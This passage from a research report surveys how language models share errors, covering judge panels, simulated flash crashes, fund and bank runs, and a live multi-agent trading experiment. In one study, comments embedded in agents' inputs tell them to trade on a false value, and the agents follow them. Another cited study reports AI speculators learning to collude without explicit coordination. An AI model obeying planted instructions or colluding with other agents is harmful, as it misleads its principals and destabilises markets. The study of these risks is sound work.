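| Result if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% | Not applicable |

Counting only wrong answers matters because accurate models agree a lot anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must give the same answer to at least 80% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

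The chance level depends on the number of options. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that choose a wrong answer at random match a third of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, so a chance match is much less likely. One way to compare the leaderboards is to subtract chance agreement and divide by the largest possible excess over chance. This gives (0.42 − 0.127)/(1 − 0.127), or 0.34, for Hugging Face and 0.40 for HELM, so the two results are closer than the unadjusted rates of 42% and 60%.

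The résumé figure is harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from each model's rating. If the human was too generous, both models appear too harsh. Even if all the errors were independent, and the human's varied as much as each model's, the two models' differences from the human rating would have a correlation of 0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are subjective.

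They also estimated which pairs of models agree most when both are wrong. The table shows the change in agreement, in percentage points, associated with each factor when the other factors stay the same.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

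On HELM, whether two models made the same mistakes depended much more on their accuracy than on which companies made them. When two models of average accuracy from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For a more accurate pair, the figure was about 74%. A bank could therefore choose a different supplier from its rivals and still get a model with many of the same faults.

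Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Part of the effect of accuracy may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 questions out of 100, and two models answer both correctly. Both models are marked wrong, so they appear to share two errors. This hardly matters if each model misses 30 other questions, but if each misses only 3 others, the faulty key accounts for 2 of its 5 recorded errors.

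### Tempting wrong answers

The chance levels used by Kim and colleagues assume that a model that misses a question is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. Suppose instead that such models choose one wrong option 70% of the time, another 20% and the last 10%. When two of them miss the same question, they then give the same wrong answer 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%, of the time, even if nothing else connects them. A tempting wrong answer is still a shared cause of error, so anyone who relies on both models gets little protection. But this agreement does not show that the two models are more closely related to each other than to any other model.

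In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and corrected for how tempting the wrong answers were. For each pair of models, they estimated this from the other 36. Agreement was still higher than these estimates predicted. However, their baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model still add to the excess agreement.

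They also compared how the models wrote by running a file-compression program on their answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. The average excess was 0.086 for the pairs whose writing differed most and 0.167 for the most similar pairs, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. It barely differed when pairs were grouped by how similar their answers were in meaning. A firm that wants a second model as a check might therefore learn more from comparing writing patterns than from the supplier's name, although the link is only statistical.

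Models can also agree by chance because they tend to favour particular answer letters. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, allowed for this tendency in a small exploratory test. GPT and the two smaller of three Claude models still chose the same wrong answers more often than chance.

### What a panel of models is worth

Developers often use several models to grade another model's answers and take a majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, each from a different developer. On three of the four tests, the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. Kohli calculated the panel's effective number from the correlation between the models' errors.

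| Task | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two answers is better? (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

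The panel's nine votes were therefore equivalent to about two to two and a half independent votes. On MNLI, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Kohli estimates that a unanimous answer from nine independent models of similar accuracy would almost never be wrong.

Using models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. The average correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. Keeping only the best model from each family even reduced the effective number, from 2.18 to 1.93.

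Question difficulty could explain some of this correlation. To test this, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which the human annotators disagreed about equally. The average correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty of this kind explains little. But the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models. Kohli also deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

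Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the first three tasks. This comparison is rough because Kohli draws human answers at random from the pooled responses, which ignores any lasting habits of individual annotators.

Frontier models, the most capable available, may be especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, compared with only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one, whose parameters are public. Six frontier judges were worth 1.88 independent votes. By the same formula, one frontier judge and one open-weight judge would be worth 1.87. The pair would not necessarily be as good as the six, because the open-weight judges were less accurate on this test and the effective number of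 votes does not measure accuracy.

In a second test, on safety preferences, the frontier judges were only slightly more accurate than the other judges, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.41. The similarity is therefore unlikely to arise only because accurate models miss just the hard questions. The experiment does not identify the cause.

Models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable if the error is the gap between a probability and a yes-or-no outcome, because every forecaster faces the same outcome. For example, two models that always forecast 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

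### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared misconceptions, often caused by an attractive wrong answer.

The 87% figure is not corrected for chance, and the right correction depends on how it was calculated. If it is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would score 67% on average. Some shared failures also came from the test. A few of the hardest questions were about a document that the models did not receive or a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one had contradictory figures in an answer option.

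A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot pick out the one that is right when most are wrong. The vote also included weak models, with scores as low as 0.577, so correlated errors are not the only reason it scored lower than the best model.

The vote was still useful to someone who didn't know which model to trust, because it beat the average model's accuracy of about 75% by roughly ten percentage points. But 15 independent models of average accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, so correlation removed much of the benefit of voting.

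### Shared prompts and random seeds

Agents may also act alike because they share a prompt or a source of random numbers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested this by having one model answer the same set of questions between 30 and 100 times. The model's knowledge is the same on every pass through the questions, so its chance of answering each question correctly should stay fixed. If the model tends to get a group of questions right or wrong together on the same passes, the cause must be something that the answers within a pass share.

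Ali looked for such groups in the correlations between questions. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is unusually high if the answers to many questions are right or wrong together more often than random noise would produce. In 12 runs, every answer had its own random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices as it writes. None of these runs had detectable structure. In three other runs, all the questions in a pass shared either a seed or the same five worked examples in the prompt, and all three had clear structure.

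Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters in the worked examples, so on each pass it was more likely to get a question right if its correct answer had one of those letters. Qwen2.5-7B did not copy the letters, but its answers to borderline questions were still more alike on passes that shared an example.

These results are compatible with the finding that models share errors, because Ali tested whether answers to different questions tend to be right or wrong together, while Kim and colleagues tested whether different models give the same wrong answer to one question. Answers sampled independently from one model can still repeat the same error. Ding had GPT-4.1 answer graduate-level science questions 50 times each and found that when at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

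Sharing a model and sharing a prompt are separate causes of similar behaviour. The model sets the chance of each answer, and a shared prompt can raise or lower that chance for every agent at once. Suppose 100 agents run on one model, and each sells a share on half of all days. If they choose independently, about 50 sell each day, with a standard deviation of 5. Now suppose all their prompts include the same daily briefing, which raises the chance of selling to 80% on half of the days and lowers it to 20% on the rest. Each agent still sells on half of all days, but the number selling on a given day is usually close to 80 or 20, with a standard deviation of about 30. A firm that checked only its own agent's average behaviour would not notice the difference.

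Switching some agents to another model would not help if that model responded to the briefing in the same way. Kohli's results do not settle whether it would. Changing the prompt's wording barely affected the panel's effective number, but all nine models received the same new wording each time. The test shows that no particular wording caused the correlation, but it does not show what would happen if each model had a different prompt.

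Ali's results are also limited because the models tested within a single run were small (1.7 to 8 billion parameters). In simulations, the method usually missed a common influence that affected only nine questions, so weak or narrow patterns could exist even with separate seeds.

Ali found that, across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill came from a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the content of the questions. An effect of the test format can therefore look like missing knowledge, but this one would not matter for an agent that never has to choose a letter.

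### From similar errors to similar actions

In these tests, every model receives the same question and usually has to pick an answer from a short list. A trading agent can decide what to read, how much to trade and whether to trade at all. Two agents that both overvalue a share by 10% may act differently because one has cash to spend and the other already owns as much as its limit allows. Tieman and Markou argue that comparisons of agents should cover the whole system, including instructions, memory, tools and past interactions, although they tested only the models themselves.

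Agents can also act alike without sharing an error. Two agents with opposite views of a share may both have to sell it after the same loss. And if 100 agents correctly conclude that bad news makes a company less valuable, their simultaneous sales can still push the price too far in a thin market. Measures of shared error exclude agreement on correct answers by design, so they can underestimate how often agents would trade together.

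The effect of similar judgements also depends on the rules of the market. Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate hiring by 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a different combination of model and prompt, around 20% got no interview, although some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

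The results changed when each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers. When all firms used the same model rather than different ones, hired applicants got jobs at firms they liked better, but the best-qualified applicants were less likely to be hired. Firms made the best hires when each used one of five recent models from five different AI companies. These models were more alike than a random selection, but in this simulation their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

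## Simulated markets with AI traders

In a market, one agent's order can move the price at which the others trade. Test questions do not capture this effect, because one model's answer does not change the question the next model sees. To study it, researchers have put language models into simulated markets, where they can set an asset's true value, change one feature at a time and rerun the same trading day.

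### Similar trades from different models

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* first compared models' trades outside a market. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value (what it is worth), along with recent price movements and analysts' opinions. For each model, the researchers averaged its five answers to each scenario and fitted a straight line showing how much it traded for a given gap. They call the part of a trade predicted by the line corrective, because it pushes the price towards the fundamental value, and the rest non-corrective.

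Suppose a model normally buys one share for every dollar by which an asset is underpriced. If it buys 26 shares when the gap is $20, the extra 6 are non-corrective. If another model tends to depart from its own usual amount in the same direction in the same scenarios, the two models' non-corrective trades are correlated. These trades may not be mistakes, since both models may have responded sensibly to an analyst's report.

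The variances in the paper imply an average correlation of about 0.5, so even a very large group of such models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones. More capable models were more correlated with each other, where capability meant general knowledge, reasoning and conversation rather than trading skill. Capability and a shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the differences in correlation between pairs, depending on the measure of capability. Sharing a provider had no significant effect by itself. On the HELM leaderboard, too, accuracy predicted shared mistakes better than coming from the same company did.

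The 21 pairs of models provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would, because each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model therefore affects six observations. A standard significance test that treats the pairs as independent overstates the certainty. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect of sharing a company. Weaker models may also answer more erratically. The noise left after averaging five answers would then lower their measured correlation, even if their underlying tendencies were as similar as those of stronger models.

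The paper suggests that capable models may converge because they learn from overlapping data or because developers tune them towards answers people prefer, but it tests neither explanation. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a result that fits the second explanation. In a prediction market, ten forecasters tuned on preferences were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

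### Accurate and misleading information

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* then placed agents in a market with one asset. The asset's fundamental value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. Each agent saw recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the fundamental value. The market also had a market maker and noise traders, who buy and sell at random. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average net order.

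The price stayed closer to the fundamental value as agents replaced more of the noise traders. The table shows the results when agents had replaced all of them.

| Model | Shares bought per dollar of underpricing | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests but left the largest pricing error, because its agents traded most cautiously. When the asset was underpriced by $20, an agent on Gemini would buy about 30 shares and one on Sonnet about 23, so the price took longer to correct with Sonnet. All three results are much weaker evidence about real markets than they seem, because the agents had a good estimate of the right price and replaced traders who had no information.

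In another experiment, every agent read eight comments in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the agents still improved pricing, but prices became more volatile as the agents' share of the market grew. In the misleading version, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. If the displayed value is $120 and the price is $100, an agent that believes the value is overstated by 25% calculates a true value of $96 and sells when it should buy.

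When all the traders were language-model agents and the comments agreed without noise, pricing errors reached five to seven times those in a market of noise traders. Agents running on Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. With the generic comments, all three had placed every order in the right direction.

The researchers ran each condition only five times in the first market experiment and three times in the second, so the exact multiples are uncertain. The misleading comments also included trading instructions, so the experiment partly measured how readily the agents followed instructions. Because all the agents in a run shared both a model and a set of comments, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the shared model from that of the shared comments.

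### How 400 agents crash a market

Wang and Saxena measured how three models respond to market conditions, then built simulated agents with the same responses. They showed 108 market snapshots, three times each, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each snapshot contained the price over the last five minutes and the profit or loss on a holding of 300 shares. Half also included an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

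Each combination of price change, headline and profit or loss appeared for three different stocks, which gave nine answers per combination. If a model sold in six of the nine, a simulated agent in that situation sold with a probability of two thirds. Wang and Saxena interpolated the probabilities for situations between those in the snapshots. The simulated agents therefore made separate random choices, but all agents based on the same model had the same probabilities.

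DeepSeek and Gemini always sold after the headline, and Luna did so 77% of the time, nearly always selling the whole holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a steep fall if the holding was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

The simulated market trades one asset worth $100 for an hour. The agents decide at staggered times, each once every four minutes because a published trading system took about that long to reach a decision. Other participants, called value traders, buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100. The price therefore tends to settle where their purchases match everyone else's sales.

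| Sales | Shares sold per second | Fall needed for value traders to match the sales | Average deepest fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 shares in ten minutes, no agents | 200 | $2.50 | $2.60 |
| 220,000 shares in five minutes, no agents | 733 | $9.17 | $9.20 |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the false headline | 467 | $5.83 | $9.60 |

The calculation for the agents assumes that the headline reaches 14 in 15 of them, the average in the simulation, and that each agent it reaches sells its 300 shares within four minutes. The actual fall is deeper than calculated because the orders arrive in lumps and each share sold moves the price more as the market becomes volatile. The 400 agents together sell slightly fewer shares than are sold in the first row, but in less than half the time.

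Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. After the headline, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 400. It also crashed in all five runs in which Luna made each of 400 agents' decisions live during the ten minutes after the headline, so the result does not depend on replacing the model with a table of probabilities.

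The headline is a common shock, and the agents' first sales would occur even if none could see another's trades. The sale of 220,000 shares, which imitates the size and shape of the 2010 US flash crash, lowers the price by 9.2% without any agents. DeepSeek agents respond to this fall by selling, which lowers the price further and causes other agents to sell, a form of indirect contagion. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3% (15.8% to 18.1% when the nine answers were resampled). With 400 Gemini agents it fell by 10.8%, and with Luna agents the fall stayed at 9.2%.

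Mixing the three models equally did nothing to prevent the headline crash, because all three sold on the headline. It reduced the fall in the 2010-sized crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, because the agents on Luna did not respond to falling prices. Using several models therefore protects a market only against events to which the models respond differently, and a firm may not know in advance which events those are.

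Wang and Saxena also replayed real hoaxes. Luna almost always held its shares after the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 about an attack on the White House, usually because the news was unconfirmed. Gemini sold in 28% of cases after the original tweet, which named Barack Obama, but in 96% when "the President" replaced his name. Many of Gemini's replies to the original mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax, so its low selling rate probably came from knowledge of the event, which would not help against a new hoax.

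Varying the agents' timing affected the headline crash more than mixing models did. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Crashing a deeper market also takes more agents. The figure of 400 applies to a thinly traded stock that every agent owns, and it cannot be used to estimate how many agents would endanger a large company's shares.

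### Runs on a fund and a bank

A market can also fail because investors withdraw their money. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to redeem their shares in a mutual fund. Redeeming brings a small but certain payment, while staying can pay more but pays nothing if the fund defaults. Default is more likely when economic fundamentals are weak or many other investors redeem.

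Some investors used Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm estimates the value of each action and updates the estimate after each try. All of these investors redeemed, even when fundamentals were too strong to justify redeeming. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or even a cold one.

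Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying has a 90% chance of paying 2 and a 10% chance of a default that pays nothing. Staying is then worth 1.8 on average. If an algorithm starts with that estimate and moves it halfway towards each new payoff, one default lowers it to 0.9. Redeeming then looks better, and while the algorithm redeems, it gets no new evidence about staying. An estimate that is too high is easier to correct, because the algorithm keeps staying and receives more payoffs to learn from. Many such algorithms can end up redeeming together without imitating one another, because each underestimates the value of staying after its own losses.

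Investors that ran on a language model never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. At intermediate levels, some redeemed and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. In this range, an investor does best to do what the others do, so economic theory allows either all of them to stay or all of them to redeem. The prompt gave no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Anand and colleagues used a language model to classify the written reasoning and found that the investors had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Written reasoning may not reveal what produced a decision, but the beliefs converged at very weak and very strong fundamentals, as the theory predicts.

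The language models acted more alike when each also received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the fundamentals. When investors see only a shared figure, the two outcomes are equally plausible. A private signal gives an investor a reason to favour one action and to expect others with similar signals to do the same. Danielsson and Uthemann's model of runs has a single crisis threshold for the same reason. The signals did not affect the Q-learning investors, which responded only to their past payoffs.

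Learning can also produce similar trades that benefit the traders. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, describes work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which AI speculators learned to collude without explicit coordination and earned more than they would under competition. They can do this through a price-trigger strategy, in which traders restrain their trading until the price suggests that one of them has stopped colluding, or through a self-confirming bias in learning, which resembles the hot stove effect. Anand and colleagues point out that such collusion benefits the algorithms, whereas the run on the fund harms them. In both cases, the algorithms behave similarly because they learn in the same environment, so this can happen without a shared foundation model.

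*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank run with fifteen depositors, all using the same language model. They could withdraw in any of twelve rounds, and the bank had to sell assets at a discount once its cash ran out. The depositors could not communicate and saw only their own position and the bank's condition in the previous round. The bank failed in 77% of 35 runs, five with each of seven models. In a similar game, a borrower that depended on eight creditors to renew their loans failed in 83% of runs. Both the bank and the borrower would have survived if all the depositors and creditors had stayed.

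Random draws probably contributed to these failures. Each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing, and the program then decided at random, with that probability, whether the depositor withdrew. If all fifteen depositors state 5% in every round, each has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point, and about seven withdraw on average. Each withdrawal also weakens the bank, which gives the remaining depositors more reason to leave.

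When depositors could form a coalition whose members were bound to leave their money in the bank, the failure rate dropped to 26%. Direct ties made this group safer, unlike the loans that spread losses between banks. But since all the depositors in each run of the experiment used the same model, the results do not show whether the bank would have failed less often with a mix of models.

### Less imitation, but the same information

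In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether language models imitate other traders. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with financial professionals, in which an asset may turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Herding here means ignoring the signal and following the earlier trades. In one version, the market maker doesn't know whether anything has happened to change the asset's value, so the price adjusts slowly and herding can be profitable.

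| | Professionals | Language models | Language models prompted to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

The models avoided herding partly because they ignored useful information. In one case, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored those trades and valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Including the trades raises the values to 96 and 83, so buying was the better choice after either signal. The last column shows that changing the prompt was enough to make herding common.

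The models also reacted to the colours of the signals, which the task did not require. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, 98.5% of their decisions followed the signal. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, only 50.8% did, and in another 25% the models would have traded the wrong way on both signals. Agents that share such a habit could make the same mistake without watching one another.

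Hansen and Lee suggest that reliance on private information could make market reactions more varied. This depends on agents having different information, because agents that all follow one shared signal would still trade together, like those whose prompts contained the same daily briefing. Hansen and Lee also caution that their results come from older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and may not hold for later ones.

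Shared instructions can have a similar effect. Wang and Saxena cite a market stress test by Apte (2026), *Do LLM trading agents herd?*, in which shared prompts concentrated the agents' actions. Lopez-Lira's agents followed their instructions even when this lost money, so a popular prompt with a bad strategy could lead many agents to make the same bad trades.

Small differences in prompt wording may make AI traders behave somewhat less alike. In a pilot study for *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), 44% of rewordings with the same meaning changed an agent's behaviour by more than random noise would. Firms that write their own prompts may therefore get some variety by accident, and they would lose it if they copied a published prompt.

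Wang and Saxena got mixed results when they deliberately varied the agents in their market. When they divided the agents among five investor types, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 4% of headline runs, down from about 92%, but 400 still crashed it every time. The variety also created a new danger, because one type followed price trends. Luna agents, which had not responded to falling prices under the original prompt, now deepened the 2010-sized crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

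### Why the results differ

Agents steadied prices in one market and crashed them in another largely because they had different information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, agents saw an estimate of the asset's value, so they had a reason to buy when the price fell below it. The agents in Wang and Saxena's market saw only prices, their own position and sometimes a headline, so they could not tell whether a falling price was a bargain or a warning. The effect of the misleading comments fits this explanation, because the comments made agents distrust the estimate that had kept the price steady.

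The results on runs conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues set up their bank so that its survival depended on what depositors did. This corresponds to the intermediate range in which Anand and colleagues' language models split. A split can be enough to make a bank fail if each withdrawal weakens it and the remaining depositors can leave in the next round. The bank-run results do not contradict the finding that language models stay when fundamentals are strong.

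A shared model makes agents act alike only if the prompt clearly favors one action. When the prompt is a headline about an investigation, nearly every copy of the model sells. When two actions are equally defensible, as in the fund game, random variation in the model's output can lead identical copies to choose differently. An auditor who tested a model only on balanced cases could therefore miss that its users would act alike after news of a scandal.

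A crash among AI agents also does not show that human traders would have done better. Noise traders and value traders are simple rules, not people, and the bank-run study had no human depositors. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compares humans and AI more directly, using 19 human markets and markets of 20 copies of one model under nearly the same conditions. The agents did not behave like people, so researchers cannot simply use them as stand-ins for a human market.

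Most of these simulations also start their agents from identical positions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* identifies this as the main reason agents on different models traded alike in its market, since they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real firms hold different portfolios, which should weaken the effect. But differences in the size of holdings don't help much when every agent owns the same stock and decides to sell all of it. In Wang and Saxena's market, the headline crash still occurred in every run with 200 DeepSeek agents whose holdings varied in size.

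## AI traders in live markets

Agents that buy the same share in a live market may have copied one another or merely read the same news, which is the reflection problem again. Fayaz and colleagues designed their October 2026 experiment with 200 trading agents to distinguish between these causes.

### Twenty groups of ten

The agents ran on four model families: Anthropic's Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each family had five groups of ten agents, with different rules for communication.

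| Group | What members could read | Scores they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Nothing from other agents | None |
| Competitive board | Posts on a shared message board | Individual ranks and relative returns |
| Collaborative board | Posts on a shared message board | The group's average return |
| Board with pings | Posts, plus requests that could wake a named agent | The group's average return |
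| Peer memory | The notes that other members published | Individual ranks and returns |

Each agent managed its own account and tried to do better than SPY, a fund that tracks 500 large US companies. It could also simply hold SPY. Agents had no instructions to agree with or copy one another. Over seven trading days, the 200 accounts together gained 0.6%, while SPY gained 1.9%.

The isolated groups are the baseline for how agents behave without peers. Fayaz and colleagues also recorded which posts and notes each agent received before it acted. If an agent used a rule before receiving any message that contained it, the agent cannot have copied the rule from its group.

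The queue for starting agents made a finer test possible. Each morning before the market opened, the platform began starting the 50 agents of each family, with at most nine running at a time. An agent saw only the posts that existed when it started, and its own post appeared when it finished. Two agents that started within a minute of each other could not read each other's morning posts, but one that started much later could read the earlier agent's. The order changed daily and was unrelated to the agents' returns or recent activity, so it determined nearly at random which agents could read each other's posts.

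Starting times can matter for other reasons, since one agent may trade before the market opens and another after. The isolated agents went through the same queue, so any effect of the time gap on their trades came from timing alone. Fayaz and colleagues subtracted this effect from the effect in the communicating groups.

### Similar trades without contact

All ten isolated Opus agents bought TSMC, as did the 40 Opus agents in the other groups. Only half of the isolated DeepSeek agents and a fifth of those on Grok and Sol bought it. If Opus and DeepSeek agents were equally likely to buy, there would be a 1.6% chance that all five non-buyers among their 20 isolated agents were on DeepSeek. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although TSMC was already known to stand out when it was chosen for this calculation. The model is probably the cause of the gap, but parts of the prompt outside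 the shared brief could also differ between model families.

Isolated agents also sometimes sold at around the same time. On 2 October, five isolated Sol agents sold shares in the memory-chip maker Micron within 21 minutes of one another, each citing its own test for when to sell.

Agents can appear to have copied a rule that they probably would have chosen anyway. All ten agents on Opus's board with pings adopted a warning level of 3.5% for the extra interest that risky companies pay on their bonds, and three wrote that they had taken it from the board. But nine of the ten agents on Opus's competitive board chose the same level, although no post there mentioned it.

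### What contact added

Fayaz and colleagues measured the overlap between two accounts as the share of equity they held in common, leaving out SPY. If one account has 15% in TSMC and 5% in Nvidia, and another has 8% in TSMC and 20% in an oil company, the overlap is 8%. They also counted a sale as in step if another member of the group sold the same stock within 30 minutes.

| Family | Overlap, isolated | Overlap, communicating groups | Sales in step, isolated | Sales in step, communicating groups |
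|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14% | 30–40% | 14% | 53–91% |
| Grok | 8% | 11–44% | 31% | 40–75% |
| Opus | 18% | 15–31% | 53% | 62–71% |
| Sol | 2% | 0–18% | 34% | 60–83% |

Overlap more than doubled in all four of DeepSeek's communicating groups and on Grok's three message boards, where it was 20–44%. Most of the overlap formed in the first two trading days.

For Opus, the differences in overlap between groups mainly reflect how much each group invested in SPY. The competitive board had the highest overlap, at 31%, but it kept only 33% of its equity in SPY, compared with 57% in the isolated group. Overlap was between 43% and 46% of the equity outside SPY in the isolated group and on all three boards. Sol agents kept 82% of their equity in SPY on average, which left little room for any other overlap.

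The results for sales are more consistent. The share in step was higher in all 16 communicating groups than in the same family's isolated group. Agents that own the same stocks have more opportunities to sell together, but this does not seem to fully explain the difference. In 14 of the 16 comparisons, when two agents traded the same stock in the same direction on the same day, their first trades were within 30 minutes of each other more often in the communicating group than in the isolated group. Stop orders, which sell automatically at a preset price, accounted for only 37 of the 314 sales in step.

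The queue results differed for wording and trades. An agent that could see another agent's recent post was 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse a new eight-word phrase from it (95% interval 1.7 to 11.8). Even agents that started together shared such phrases in 14% of cases, because they had received the same research or used the same templates.

The estimated effect of seeing a fresh post on trades was 2.4 percentage points, with an interval from −4.1 to 9.3. The test therefore probably rules out an effect of ten points but not one of five. For comparison, pairs of communicating agents placed a matching order on 21% of mornings. The test also covers only posts from the same morning, and an agent may act on a plan it read about the day before. Fayaz and colleagues think this delay explains most of the matching sales.

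Some trading rules did spread over several days. On 2 October, an agent on Opus's collaborative board proposed halving its holding of a semiconductor fund if the fund fell more than 2% behind SPY in a day while other parts of the market surged. Five members repeated the rule within 80 minutes, and all ten were using it in their reasoning or notes by the next trading day. Only one agent in Opus's other groups used it, so its spread is stronger evidence of influence than that of the 3.5% warning level.

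Errors also spread by direct contagion, through the notes that agents published. An agent in DeepSeek's peer-memory group mistook a report about a March attack on US soldiers for news of a new attack, and noted it as a reason to keep its energy shares. Another agent repeated the claim about two minutes later. A third published a correction within eight minutes, but the first agent's notes still described a new attack three days later.

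Communication could also help agents avoid the same trade. In Grok's peer-memory group, at least five agents wrote that stocks in the others' notes were crowded or that they would not copy them. The group's overlap was only 11%, and its 2.3% return was the highest of the 20 groups. Its members were inconsistent, though, and one bought a stock minutes after calling it crowded. On Opus's collaborative board, three agents set their selling prices for TSMC above the others' so that the whole group would not sell at once.

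The two groups with the worst returns each had the highest overlap in their model family. All ten members of each group had traded semiconductor shares, which cost DeepSeek's peer-memory group about $17,400 and Grok's board with pings about $19,700. These losses came from a common shock, since the simulated orders could not lower prices. DeepSeek's board with pings gained 2.0% with an overlap of 34%, so overlap does not always lead to losses.

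### How far the experiment can be trusted

Each family had only one group per set of rules, so an early accident in one group could look like an effect of its rules. The rules also combined a channel with particular instructions and scores. On the first day, a technical fault cancelled 91 sessions in communicating groups and none in isolated ones.

All four families shared research models, which may have made them more alike. This sharing also means that none of the groups shows what one model does by itself. Unlike the simulated crashes, the experiment could not measure losses from price impact.

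Fayaz and colleagues call the study exploratory because they developed their analysis after seeing interim results. They work for Infinite Ascent, the Stockholm company that ran the experiment on its own trading system, and the records are not public. Outside researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many groups to check the results.

### Agents that grow alike over time

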